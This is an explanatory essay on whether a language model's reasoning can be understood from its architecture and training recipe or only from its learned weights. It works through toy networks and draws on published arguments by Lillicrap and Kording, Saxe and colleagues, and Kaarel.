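# Can a reasoning AI system be understood from its fixed architecture and what it learns?

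## What is fixed, what is learned, and what it means to understand the system

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. It has two parts: ordinary code, which people write, and a very long list of numbers, which a training procedure sets. The procedure starts the numbers at random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the program predicts its training text well. Researchers disagree over which of these parts a person has to know to understand how such a system reasons, partly because they use a few words loosely.

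The *architecture* is the fixed structure of the network, meaning which operations it performs, in what order, and with how many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The *learned content* is whatever the weights encode after training, whether facts, concepts or procedures. Training also needs a *learning rule*, which is the procedure that changes the weights; an *objective*, which is the quantity that training improves, such as accuracy in predicting the next piece of text; and data. Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, list architecture, learning rule and objective as the three components that designers specify, and add that designers do not craft the particular computations the network ends up performing. Those three components and the training data make up the *training recipe*. The *substrate* is the architecture and the learning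 rule without any learned content.

### One forward pass and one training step

*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that builds, trains and runs a small transformer, the type of architecture behind nearly all current language models. The model has 4,192 weights and is trained on about 32,000 first names. Its *tokens*, the units it reads and writes, are the 26 letters and one marker for the start and end of a name. Karpathy describes everything beyond this file as "just efficiency", which is fair for the basic training on text but slightly overstated for the further rounds of training that reasoning models go through.

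A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output with the weights held fixed. Suppose the program has read "emm" and has to predict the fourth letter of "emma".

1. It looks up a row of 16 weights for the current letter and another row of 16 for the letter's position, and adds the two rows. The second "m" is now a list of 16 numbers.
2. It multiplies that list by three tables of weights and gets three new lists, the query, the key and the value. It compares the current query with the key of every letter so far (by multiplying them number by number and adding up), converts the results into fractions that sum to one, and mixes the letters' values in those proportions. This is *attention*, and four copies of it, called heads, run side by side on four numbers each. Nowhere else in the program can information from earlier letters reach the current one.
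3. It expands the result to 64 numbers, replaces every negative number with zero, and shrinks the list back to 16.
4. It multiplies the 16 numbers by a last table of weights to get 27 scores, one per token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

After the second and third steps, the program adds what it has computed to the list it started that step with, and at several points it rescales the list to a standard size. This completes the architecture. To explain attention, Karpathy suggests that at the second "m" the model "might" learn a query that matches recent vowels, so that the "e" gets a high share. He is right to say "might", because the code makes the program compare queries with keys, but which letters match which queries depends on the weights, and a reader of the code can only guess.

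Training begins where the forward pass ends. The right answer after "emm" is "a", and the program computes the *loss* at that position as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "a". A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. An even guess among 27 tokens gives −log(1/27), or about 3.3. The program averages the losses over the name and then works backwards through its own arithmetic to find, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the weight's *gradient*. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

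new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Karpathy gives a toy case with two numbers. Let the loss be L = a·b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L = 8. The gradient for a is b + 1 = 4, and the gradient for b is a = 2. A step size of 0.01 moves a to 1.96 and b to 2.98, and the loss drops to about 7.80. Training microgpt adjusts 4,192 numbers at once in a similar way, using Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that sets each weight's step from running averages of its recent gradients. After 1,000 steps, each on a single name, the loss falls from 3.3 to around 2.37. This means the probability the model gives the right letter, as a geometric average, rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. The model now produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", though nobody wrote rules for them.

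The code that computes the forward pass is identical before and after training. The model generates plausible names instead of noise only because the values of its 4,192 parameters have changed.

Larger models produce longer outputs by repeating the same steps. *GPT-OSS*, a set of teaching slides from Oakland University, shows the code of gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. The code's generation loop runs the network on the text so far, picks a token, appends it and starts again. gpt-oss is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it generates a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that becomes part of its input. The loop has no special step for reasoning. It generates the chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and the weights don't change.

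### How lopsided the two parts are

As models get larger, their weights grow far more than their code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Architecture and Code Overview* counts 827 lines in the file that defines the model and 1,686 in the four program files together. An AI system generated that overview, so the count needs checking, but it is consistent with the 38.6 kilobytes that DeepSeek's repository lists for the model file. By that count, the model has nearly two billion weights for each line in that file. The whole code folder is 76.3 kilobytes, while DeepSeek stores the weights in dozens of files of 13.9 gigabytes, each about 180,000 times as large as the folder. Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The company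 opened it for download in July 2026, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

One line of the gpt-oss code shows the difference between what is fixed and what is learned. It reserves space for an array of 128 × 5,760 × 2,880 numbers, about 2.1 billion, without filling in their values. The line runs once for each of the larger model's 36 layers, reserving space for about 76 billion numbers in all. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* puts the model's total at 117 billion, so this line fixes the shape of about two thirds of the model. A separate routine later copies in the learned values from a file.

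The training recipe is long even though its code is short, because it also includes the data. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the first phase of this model's training used more than 32 trillion tokens.

### A network small enough to read

A single artificial neuron has the same two parts, and a person can check everything about it by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

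w1·x1 + w2·x2 > t

and otherwise 0. The formula is the architecture. The weights are w1, w2 and the threshold t, which training can adjust like the other two.

With w1 = w2 = 1 and t = 1.5, the neuron computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If t is 0.5 instead, it computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. The last column shows a third function, exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

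| x1 | x2 | Sum | AND (t = 1.5) | OR (t = 0.5) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No choice of w1, w2 and t gives XOR. Suppose one did. The first row requires 0 ≤ t, the second w2 > t, and the third w1 > t. Adding the last two gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w1 + w2 > t. But the fourth row requires w1 + w2 ≤ t, which is a contradiction.

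There are sixteen ways to fill in an output column for four rows, and the neuron can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite, which is 1 when the inputs agree. From the architecture alone, we therefore cannot tell whether a given neuron computes AND or OR, but we can rule out XOR. Theorists have proved similar limits for transformers.

The limit comes from this architecture, not from neurons in general. Three neurons can compute XOR if the first computes OR, the second computes AND, and the third outputs 1 when the first result minus the second exceeds 0.5.

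Training can also set the neuron's weights, using a procedure older than gradient descent called the perceptron rule. Gradient descent doesn't work here because the output jumps from 0 to 1 and its slope is zero everywhere else. The perceptron rule starts with both weights and t at zero and goes through the four rows in order, repeatedly. If the neuron outputs 0 where it should output 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers t by 1. If the neuron outputs 1 where it should output 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises t by 1. On the OR column, the rule makes its last correction in the third pass and ends with w1 = 1, w2 = 1, t = 0. On the AND column, it takes five passes and ends with w1 = 2, w2 = 1, t = 2, while on the XOR column it never stops making corrections.

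The AND result is correct on all four rows, but it is not what a person would have written. The first input counts twice as much as the second only because of the order in which the rows came up.

### Three claims about what is enough

People who say a network's design is all one needs to know may mean either of two things, and both differ from the claim that the design and weights together are enough.

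The *architecture-only view* is that knowing the architecture is enough to understand the system. For the neuron, this means knowing the formula, but the formula doesn't determine which of fourteen functions the neuron computes. People who say a language model is "only matrix multiplication" are appealing to this view.

On the *training-recipe view*, someone who also knows the learning rule, the objective and the data does not need to examine the trained weights. The remark that a model "only predicts the next token" belongs to this view because it describes the objective. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) also takes this view, although its point that under 100 lines of code can define an object-recognising network is easy to mistake for the architecture-only view. For the neuron, the recipe is far more informative than the formula. Anyone who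 knows that the rule ran on the AND column until it made no more corrections knows which function the neuron learned, without looking at the weights. Anyone who also knows the starting values and the order of the rows can repeat the run on paper and arrive at 2, 1 and 2. In that sense the recipe determines the weights, but someone who repeats the run and reads off the result is no longer relying on the recipe alone.

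The *full-description view* is that the architecture and the trained weights together are enough to understand the system. It doesn't matter whether the weights came from the perceptron rule or were written by hand. The view is trivially true in one respect, because the architecture and weights determine the probabilities the network computes for every input. Whether a person who has both understands anything is less obvious, and depends on what "understand" means.

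### Four things "understand" can mean

Someone trying to understand the system may want to predict what it will do, explain how it reached a particular answer, build a system like it, or know what would happen if something about it changed. These goals differ even for a single neuron.

The two AND neurons above, one set by hand (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5) and one trained (weights 2 and 1, threshold 2), have the same table of inputs and outputs. Someone who has only that table can predict both perfectly but can't tell them apart. Lowering each threshold by 1 turns the hand-set neuron into OR, but makes the trained neuron output x1 regardless of x2. Perfect predictions of the original neurons would not have revealed this difference.

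The weights show how the trained neuron differs from the hand-set one, and they explain any single answer. Given the inputs 1 and 0, the trained neuron outputs 0 because its sum is 2, which does not exceed its threshold of 2. Any larger sum would have changed the answer, whereas the hand-set neuron's sum was half a unit below its threshold. But a person who knows only these numbers has no method for finding new ones. This hardly matters for a single neuron, because a few minutes of trial and error will find weights for any function it can compute. With a trillion weights, trial and error is hopeless, so building the system requires a method for finding them.

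The reverse case is someone who has the perceptron rule and the data but never looks at the resulting neuron. This person can build an AND neuron, and knows that relabeling the two middle rows as 1 and running the rule again would produce an OR neuron. But they can't say what would happen to the finished AND neuron if its threshold dropped by 1. So a person can know what changes to the training would do without knowing what changes to the trained system would do, and vice versa.

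Developers of large models have a good deal of the first kind of understanding. *Kimi K2* (2025) modified the learning rule to fix an instability in training, then trained a model with 1 trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike in the loss. Its developers knew what the change would do well enough to risk a very expensive training run on it. That knowledge doesn't help explain how the model arrives at its answer to a particular question.

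Size also causes the most trouble for explanation. The neuron's arithmetic, three numbers and a comparison, fully explains its output. The arithmetic of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just as open to inspection, but NVIDIA reports that about 49 billion of its weights take part in producing each token. A complete and accurate record of one short answer would contain trillions of multiplications, and a person could study it for a lifetime without finding out why the model gave that answer and not another.

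## The case that the fixed part is what there is to understand

Lillicrap and Kording start from the same gap between having a complete record of a network and understanding it. They write that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how an image classifier tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go program picks one move over another. But the code that trained these networks fits on a few computer screens, and students who are taught it come away with a working grasp of it. They conclude that, for now, the rules by which a network develops and learns are the part worth trying to understand.

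### Why a short description matters

This conclusion rests on the claim that people have so far understood only things they could describe compactly. The practical reason is that someone who knows a training procedure a few pages long can replace one part and apply the variant to a new problem, which they couldn't do with a list of several million weights. Someone given a trained classifier without knowing how it was trained could use it to label pictures and do little else.

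Lillicrap and Kording use two board games to show what they mean by compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. A fact that rules out half of the possible games is very useful in tic-tac-toe, where 18 such facts would single out one game, but much less useful in Go, where it would take more than 5,300. They also think the rules of good Go play are "heavy tailed", meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still improve a player's game a great deal.

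But a short strategy can cover an unlimited number of possible games. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. This works for any number of heaps of any size, so the number of possible games can't be what makes Go hard to summarise. The case that Go has no short strategy therefore rests on the long failure of players and instruction-book writers to find one, which is good evidence but not proof.

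For neural networks, the evidence came from attempts to compress them. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could read the compressed versions. Researchers struggled to translate even the small networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form people can read.

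### Balloons and Go

Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the world that a network learns from. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody is born knowing these facts, and they can't be derived from a shorter set. The paper cites estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches people in every area has to store this kind of information somewhere, and a hundred lines of code can't contain it. Scientists do have good compact models where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns.

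This is convincing for a language model, which has to know about balloons, but much less so for Go. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go from the rules and by playing against itself, without any human games. Its weights contain nothing like the facts about balloons. In principle they even have a very short description, because the training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training determine them, much as the perceptron rule and its data determined the AND neuron's 2, 1 and 2. But someone with this description still can't say why the program prefers a certain move.

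A network can be hard to understand because it holds many unrelated facts, as an encyclopedia does, or because working out the consequences of a short description takes an enormous calculation. Lillicrap and Kording treat both as a lack of compactness, but that term only really fits the first case. Go somewhat weakens their argument, since a compact description exists and people still don't understand the play. Compactness is therefore clearly not sufficient for understanding, though it may be necessary.

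The training data, which makes up most of a language model's recipe, is no easier to take in. Lillicrap and Kording note that one person could read out the contents and label of every image to another, and the listener would still not grasp the whole. They therefore recommend studying the other three ingredients of the training recipe, which are objectives, learning rules and architectures, even though by their own account the data supplies most of the information in the finished network.

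### The same advice for neuroscience

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They expect no short summary of the connection strengths in an adult brain, because these reflect a lifetime of experience. Evolution supplies a more limited amount of information. Human DNA can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is about an eighteenth of just one of the files in which DeepSeek stores its model's weights. Much of the DNA is redundant, and most genes probably have little to do with the brain.

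Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had already proposed, in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, that the brain optimises objectives, which vary between brain regions and over development. Richards and colleagues, a group of about thirty that included Lillicrap and Kording, then argued that a greater focus on objectives, learning rules and architectures would speed up neuroscience. To explain a visual area, a researcher following this programme would ask which combination of the three produces responses like those of its neurons, and would put less emphasis on cataloguing what each neuron responds to.

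Andrew Saxe belonged to the same group but had reservations. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) complain in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that the programme offers "only the scantiest roadmap" for research. If a brain's computations emerge from optimisation, hypotheses about the brain have to be about design choices, and nobody has good principles for making those choices.

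A good match to brain recordings is only weak evidence that the brain uses a particular design, because very different networks can match almost equally well. Saxe and colleagues report that the best image classifiers explain about 60% of the variation in neurons' responses in a high-level visual area of monkeys, but networks that are far worse at classifying explain only 5% less. For most visual regions, even the gap between trained networks and networks with random weights is small. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on models of altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison as showing that very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well.

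### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe and colleagues prefer to simplify networks until their course of learning has an exact solution. They use these networks to explain how children acquire concepts. Children learn to separate animals from plants before they separate roses from daisies, learn in sudden stages, and make odd mistakes along the way, such as thinking that worms have bones.

A chain of two weights is enough to show where the stages and their order come from. The chain takes an input x and outputs w2·w1·x. Training should bring the output to s·x, where s is the strength of some regularity in the data. Write a for the product w1·w2, and let the loss be ½(s − a)². The gradient for w1 is then −w2·(s − a), and the gradient for w2 is −w1·(s − a), so each weight moves slowly while the other is small. If the two start out equal and the training steps are tiny, a grows at the rate

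2a·(s − a)

A single weight in place of the chain would grow at the rate s − a.

Let a start at 0.01. In the chain, a strong regularity with s = 3 reaches half its final strength at time 0.95, and a weaker one with s = 1 reaches half at time 2.30. Both stay close to zero for a while and then rise steeply. A single weight has no slow start and gets halfway at about time 0.69 whether s is 3 or 1.

A deep linear network has no step like microgpt's replacement of negative numbers with zero. If it starts from suitable small weights, it behaves like many such chains side by side. The distinction between animals and plants affects more things, and more of their properties, than the distinction between roses and daisies, so it has a larger s and the network learns it sooner.

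The chain and the single weight both end at a = s, so someone who examined only the finished networks would see that they compute the same function, but not that one of them had gone through stages. This is probably the best argument for studying the recipe, because the architecture, the learning rule and a summary of the data explain the stages without the trained weights. But it rests on deep linear networks, which can compute only what a single layer can, however many layers they have. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge the worry that such results might not carry over to large networks, but think simplified models are worth having because they give predictions that experiments can refute.

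### One algorithm, many settings

The history of AI seems to favour a similar division between what people design and what a system learns. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, and how general methods of search or learning eventually beat those programs by using far more computing power. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He also wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents, but his examples don't support this, because they only concern which programs perform best. People can still learn a lot about something they couldn't design, as biologists do when they take cells apart.

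Some people who work on AI safety make a more ambitious argument. They say there may be infinitely many facts to learn, useful strategies for thinking, and strategies for choosing among those strategies, but a finite learning algorithm that people could read and understand can find them all. They also say the human genome builds such an algorithm into the brain. In their view, someone who knew the algorithm and why it worked would have the explanation that matters.

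An obvious reply is that there is no single best learning algorithm. Suppose a learner has seen A and B followed by C a few times and now sees A and B again. How confidently should it expect C? One simple family of rules estimates the probability as

(times C followed + k) / (times A and B appeared + 2k)

where k is a setting for how cautious the learner is.

| Experience so far | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
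|---|---|---|---|
| C followed both times | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| C followed all ten times | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| C followed 72 times, then failed to follow twice | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The best value of k is low in a regular world and high in a noisy one. The best memory length also depends on the world, and a learner with a short memory would give more weight to the two recent failures in the last row. Defenders of the argument accept all this but don't think it matters, because the three learners nearly agree after 74 observations, even though they disagree widely after two. Their practical example is AlphaZero, which played far better than any human even though nobody found the ideal settings for it, if there are any. With perfect settings it might have needed half as many practice games, which would have saved some computing time and changed little else.

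Research on architectures offers some support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small repeated filters, perform about as well as transformers on images when both get the same data, computing power and training methods. This suggests that many designs can work. It also makes a model's success harder to explain by the details of its architecture, because a very different architecture would have succeeded too.

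The argument is weakest where it appeals to the brain. Critics object that nobody has written down the brain's supposed learning algorithm or shown that the genome builds one. Saxe and colleagues describe experiments that could narrow the possibilities. When people practise judging the tilt of a pattern, gradient descent should change the most informative neurons most, whereas a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together should change the most active ones most. Such findings exclude some candidates, but Saxe and colleagues write that they "do not pin down the exact algorithm".

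This objection fails for a language model, because anyone can read its learning rule. But people who make the argument tend to have a different algorithm in mind, one that would let a machine learn and work things out on its own in a way that existing models can't. This algorithm is supposed to find everything, which a language model's learning rule may not do, but nobody has written the algorithm down.

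Extra data also makes settings unimportant only if the learner can represent the right answer. The single neuron never learns XOR. Critics make the same point with a chimpanzee, which would not come up with general relativity no matter how much evidence it saw. AlphaZero's strength at board games doesn't show whether its method has such gaps elsewhere. Defenders could reply that the neuron's gap follows from its formula, so looking for such gaps is one more reason to study the fixed part. They have a harder time answering the objection that people acquire most of their mathematical ability after birth, so an inborn algorithm may be only a small part of what needs explaining.

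### Whether understanding the code is enough

A few months after Lillicrap and Kording's paper, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) published a reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?* They object that a person can understand a network's code without understanding the network, just as describing the brain in terms of physics would not amount to understanding the brain.

Ierusalem and Senin think the code is easy to understand because programmers know a program at every level, from single instructions to its overall purpose, and know how the levels connect. They don't think the reason is that the code is short, since people would still understand the code better than the weights in a model with 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights. A programmer can trace how a mistake in ordinary code affects the rest of the program, but often nobody can say what a mistake in the design of a deep network will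 do, or even why it is a mistake.

The example shows that length alone doesn't determine whether a description can be understood, since a thousand weights are easy to print but hard to understand. It is weaker evidence that compactness is unnecessary, because a patient person can still read 10,000 lines, unlike a trillion weights. Lillicrap and Kording's argument requires only that people can no longer follow a description beyond some length.

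Ierusalem and Senin's own standard for understanding neural networks is very high. Someone who met it could be told that the best model for a task has 100 layers and correctly reply that it has 101. Few sciences could meet such a standard, but it is still a fair test of the recipe-first position on its own terms, because someone who understands a recipe ought to know what changing it will do.

### What a person who knows the recipe can do

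Knowledge of the recipe is most useful for building a system, as every large language model shows, but much of that knowledge is know-how. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they write that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and they call the field's understanding "primitive". They think the obstacle is the complexity of the interactions among the recipe's four ingredients.

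The recipe also helps people work out what a change to the training would do, though only for some changes. One success concerns the step size in gradient descent. In ordinary transformers, the best step size shrinks as the network gets wider, so a developer who found a good value for a small model could not use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues describe a theory that writes the step size as

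step size = base value × widthᶜ

and works out which exponent c keeps the network learning useful features as its width grows towards infinity. When developers scale their settings this way, the best base value hardly changes with width. They can find it on a cheap model and use it on an expensive one. This falls well short of knowing whether 101 layers beat 100, but it is the right kind of knowledge, and nobody has to inspect a trained weight to use it.

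Prediction is possible mostly for totals and averages. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics", a theory of training modelled on physics, and they expect it to describe coarse statistics such as a network's overall performance. Such a theory might predict how often a model will make mistakes without predicting which questions it will get wrong. For microgpt, it might predict a final loss of 2.37, but not that the model would generate the name "vialan".

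The recipe is least useful for explaining a particular answer or predicting the effect of changing the finished network. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to settle questions of meaning by itself. For those questions they turn to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the procedures a network has learned from its weights and internal activity. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

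Physics also suggests what a description between the code and the weights could look like. Nobody can follow every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe the gas well enough to predict and control it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anything similar will work for a brain on complicated tasks. They argue that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. The same objection applies to describing what a trained network knows about balloons. It is weaker against learning mechanics, which also borrows from the physics of gases, because a theory of overall performance can average over the differences between individual weights.

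Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless concede that people may one day understand trained networks. Such a network must be far easier to study than a brain, since researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment on it. Lillicrap and Kording also say that understanding may be impossible, and they suggest looking for a proof of this. Theorists have since proved limits on how simple some kinds of explanation can be.

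Lillicrap and Kording would count a network as understood if someone could find an intermediate language, more compact than the weights, in which a person could write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without any training. The AND neuron easily meets this test, because anyone who understands it can write down its two weights, 1 and 1, and its threshold, 1.5. Lillicrap and Kording offered no such language for the large networks of 2019.

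But this tests whether people can build a network by hand, and they may be able to explain one long before they can build one. A cardiologist can explain why a patient's heart failed, and predict what a drug will do to it, without being able to build a heart.

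## The case that the fixed part leaves the reasoning unexplained

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the argument about a single readable learning algorithm in a comment on Kaarel's *An Advent of Thought* (2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The essay defends nearly the opposite view. Kaarel accepts that something that does impressive mathematics could arise on a substrate people understand, but writes that in this case "you won't be understanding this thing doing impressive math". Its builders would be like someone who knows a universe's physical laws and starting state but doesn't understand the life that later appears in it.

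His argument runs over several notes and has roughly six steps:

1. Mathematics is an *infinite endeavour*, meaning that after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than people have done so far.
2. If an endeavour is infinite, then working out how to do it well is infinite too.
3. Working out how to do mathematics is a large part of working out how to think. So "how should one think?" is also an infinite question, and no finite account of thinking is definitive.
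4. A system that gets far in mathematics with a realistic amount of computing has to keep finding new ways to think, and these become part of the system.
5. Someone who knows only the structure the system started with doesn't know the ways of thinking it has acquired since.
6. So this person doesn't understand how the system does mathematics.

Kaarel typically gives his individual claims a probability of 85% or more, and admits that many of them need more thought.

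### What "infinite" means here

An endeavour is infinite only if it has more "genuine novelty" left than people have already dealt with, so an endless list of tasks is not enough. Kaarel imagines someone who wakes up every morning in a locked room with a button and gets a reward for each day they press it. They always have more presses ahead of them than behind them, but the task presents hardly any new challenge, so he doesn't want to count it as infinite.

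He pictures progress as collecting pieces of different sizes. If the sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2, and the first ten leave less than 0.002 to find. This endeavour is finite in his sense, although the pieces never run out. If the sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. The first thousand pieces add up to about 7.5 and the first million to about 14.4, so progress becomes very slow, but more always remains than anyone has collected.

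Kaarel acknowledges that he gives little justification for the claim that mathematics is infinite. He relies mainly on the impression that the important results and ideas still to come outweigh those known today, and he asks readers who don't share this impression to think of mathematics in 1900. The history of mathematics can't settle the matter, just as someone who had seen only the first two terms, 1 and 1/2, couldn't tell which of the two series above they belonged to. But few people would dispute the weaker claim that a thousand years of human research wouldn't come close to finishing mathematics, and Kaarel thinks that claim would be enough.

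How to measure progress is less clear. Kaarel acknowledges that mathematics may look finite to someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem. Ishual, a commenter on the essay, describes a game with an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last. The first puzzle is worth half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. A player who solves the first ten has more than 99.9% of the points, even though infinitely many puzzles remain.

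A reasoning system might be like this game, if a few procedures account for nearly everything it does and endless oddities account for the rest. Or it might be like Go as Lillicrap and Kording see it, where no short list covers most of good play. Kaarel's argument rules out neither possibility, and people can only find out which is right by studying actual systems.

### From mathematics to thinking

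Mathematicians study vector spaces and also think with them. Kaarel describes how students new to linear algebra translate each problem back into terms they already know, and later think directly in vectors and linear maps. A good new mathematical object therefore usually brings a new way of thinking, so if there is no end to such objects, there is probably no end to new ways of thinking.

This doesn't hold for every endless subject. Nim has an unlimited number of positions, but its winning strategy fits in one sentence. Kaarel can answer that the positions contain little novelty, but then he needs an independent way to tell that mathematics contains a lot. He also considers a stricter definition, on which an endeavour is infinite if no finite procedure handles it even moderately well. As he notes, working out how to do an infinite endeavour is then infinite by definition. But calling mathematics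 infinite in this sense assumes that no finite procedure handles it even moderately well, which is most of what the argument was meant to establish. The looser definition is better, even though it leaves the step from mathematics to methods plausible but unproved.

The step from mathematical thinking to thinking in general is easier to accept. Mathematical thinking is a kind of thinking, and Kaarel would find it very strange if it were endless but thinking as a whole were not. He also argues that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all infinite or all finite, because words, notation and the scientific method are technologies for thinking. By this argument, someone who doubts that mathematics is endless but expects people to keep inventing useful devices forever should also conclude that thinking is endless.

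Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no best method. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the faster program can be beaten in the same way, without end. Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, cites the theorem in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). It is a mathematical case of what Kaarel believes about thinking, but the known examples are artificial. The faster programs gain their speed by looking up facts that the slower ones have to compute, as a commenter on Wyeth's post explains, and this is not much like inventing the vector space.

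### Whether a short theory could still cover most of it

Kaarel doubts that some simple higher-level structure organises the endless ways of thinking. His example is how people form new concepts. He lists eleven methods, such as working through small cases until a pattern shows, generalising something they already have, borrowing from a familiar subject, and deciding what a concept should do and then looking for something that does it. He doesn't think a formula lies behind them. Jonas Hallgren, another commenter, suggested that the same patterns might recur at every level, in thinking, in thinking about thinking, and so on. Kaarel replied that at each further level people still have to work out how to think about an endlessly rich subject.

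This reply doesn't fully answer the suggestion. A theory built on patterns that recur at every level would not be definitive, but it could be very useful. Natural selection is a theory of this kind. Nobody could have used it to predict the giraffe, but it explains a great deal about a process that keeps producing new organisms.

Wyeth also makes the comparison with biology in *We are confused about agency*. He expects a theory of agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals, to contain some general principles and many different mechanisms. In the comments, he doubts that a finite list of concepts would be enough for such a theory, because "agents invent theory, so agent theory keeps pulling more stuff into itself". If the theory includes probability, for instance, it is hard to say why it should include only the basic rules and not the statistics that agents go on to develop.

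Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom Kaarel credits as an influence, agreed with this remark and cited *An Advent of Thought* in support. But he also thinks that a core theory of agents may remain. It would cover what a mind converges on over time, what determines its ultimate effects on the world, and what survives when it modifies itself. Reasoning with probabilities might be one such element. He compares this to a laptop's operating system, which needs complicated code to handle the keyboard, screen and network. Programmers build the system in layers on clear principles, which makes it much easier to understand than a heap of machine code.

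Kaarel could accept most of this. He rejects only a definitive account, and he thinks it makes sense to look for broad statements that touch many aspects of thinking. So even if thinking is endless, a theory could still cover a large part of what people want to know.

### A finite machine that does mathematics for ever

Kaarel considers an objection to his own view. The present state of the universe can plausibly be described in finitely many words, and the universe will plausibly go on to do a great deal of mathematics. Someone could presumably turn this description into a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and writes on an unlimited tape. That table would be a finite procedure for doing mathematics. Kaarel answers that anything that got very far in mathematics would keep reinventing its ways of thinking on roughly every level, so he wouldn't call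 it a fixed protocol. He admits that this notion "could use being made more precise".

Separating the machine's substrate from what it learns makes the objection more precise. The substrate is a table of rules that never changes, and everything the machine learns is on the tape. If "protocol" means only the table, mathematics has a finite protocol and the objection succeeds, but if it also includes the tape, the protocol isn't fixed. Kaarel's answer therefore lets him accept that a finite specification exists, as long as he can show that people who have it still don't understand the machine. His argument then depends much more on what counts as understanding than on infinity.

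A short, finite procedure can eventually prove any mathematical statement that has a proof. It writes out every possible string of symbols in order and checks whether each is a valid proof of the statement. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, which is why Kaarel insists on asking how quickly a system can prove things, not whether it eventually could.

Levin search, a cleverer procedure, runs all possible programs side by side and gives each n-bit program 1/2ⁿ of the computing time. It checks their outputs and stops when one is a proof. If some 1,000-bit program would find the proof in time T, Levin search needs at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × T. The factor is the same however hard the theorem is, so in a technical sense Levin search nearly matches the best method there is. In practice it is useless, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. In the discussion of *We are confused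 about agency*, Wyeth mentions it among the tools for a theory of self-improving systems and says that such systems tend to be impractical.

Levin search is a good test of Kaarel's position because anyone can understand all of its fixed part. If it somehow found a proof within a reasonable time, a person who wanted to know how would have to study the program that produced the proof, because the description of Levin search doesn't specify what that program does.

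### Whether a successful system has to change how it thinks

Kaarel claims that a system people understand through its fixed structure will make no real progress in mathematics unless it has more computing power than would fit in our galaxy. If such a system does make progress, he says, people don't really understand it. He has in mind systems that derive consequences from given axioms by a simple rule, or that fill in a model of the world using an apparatus designed in advance.

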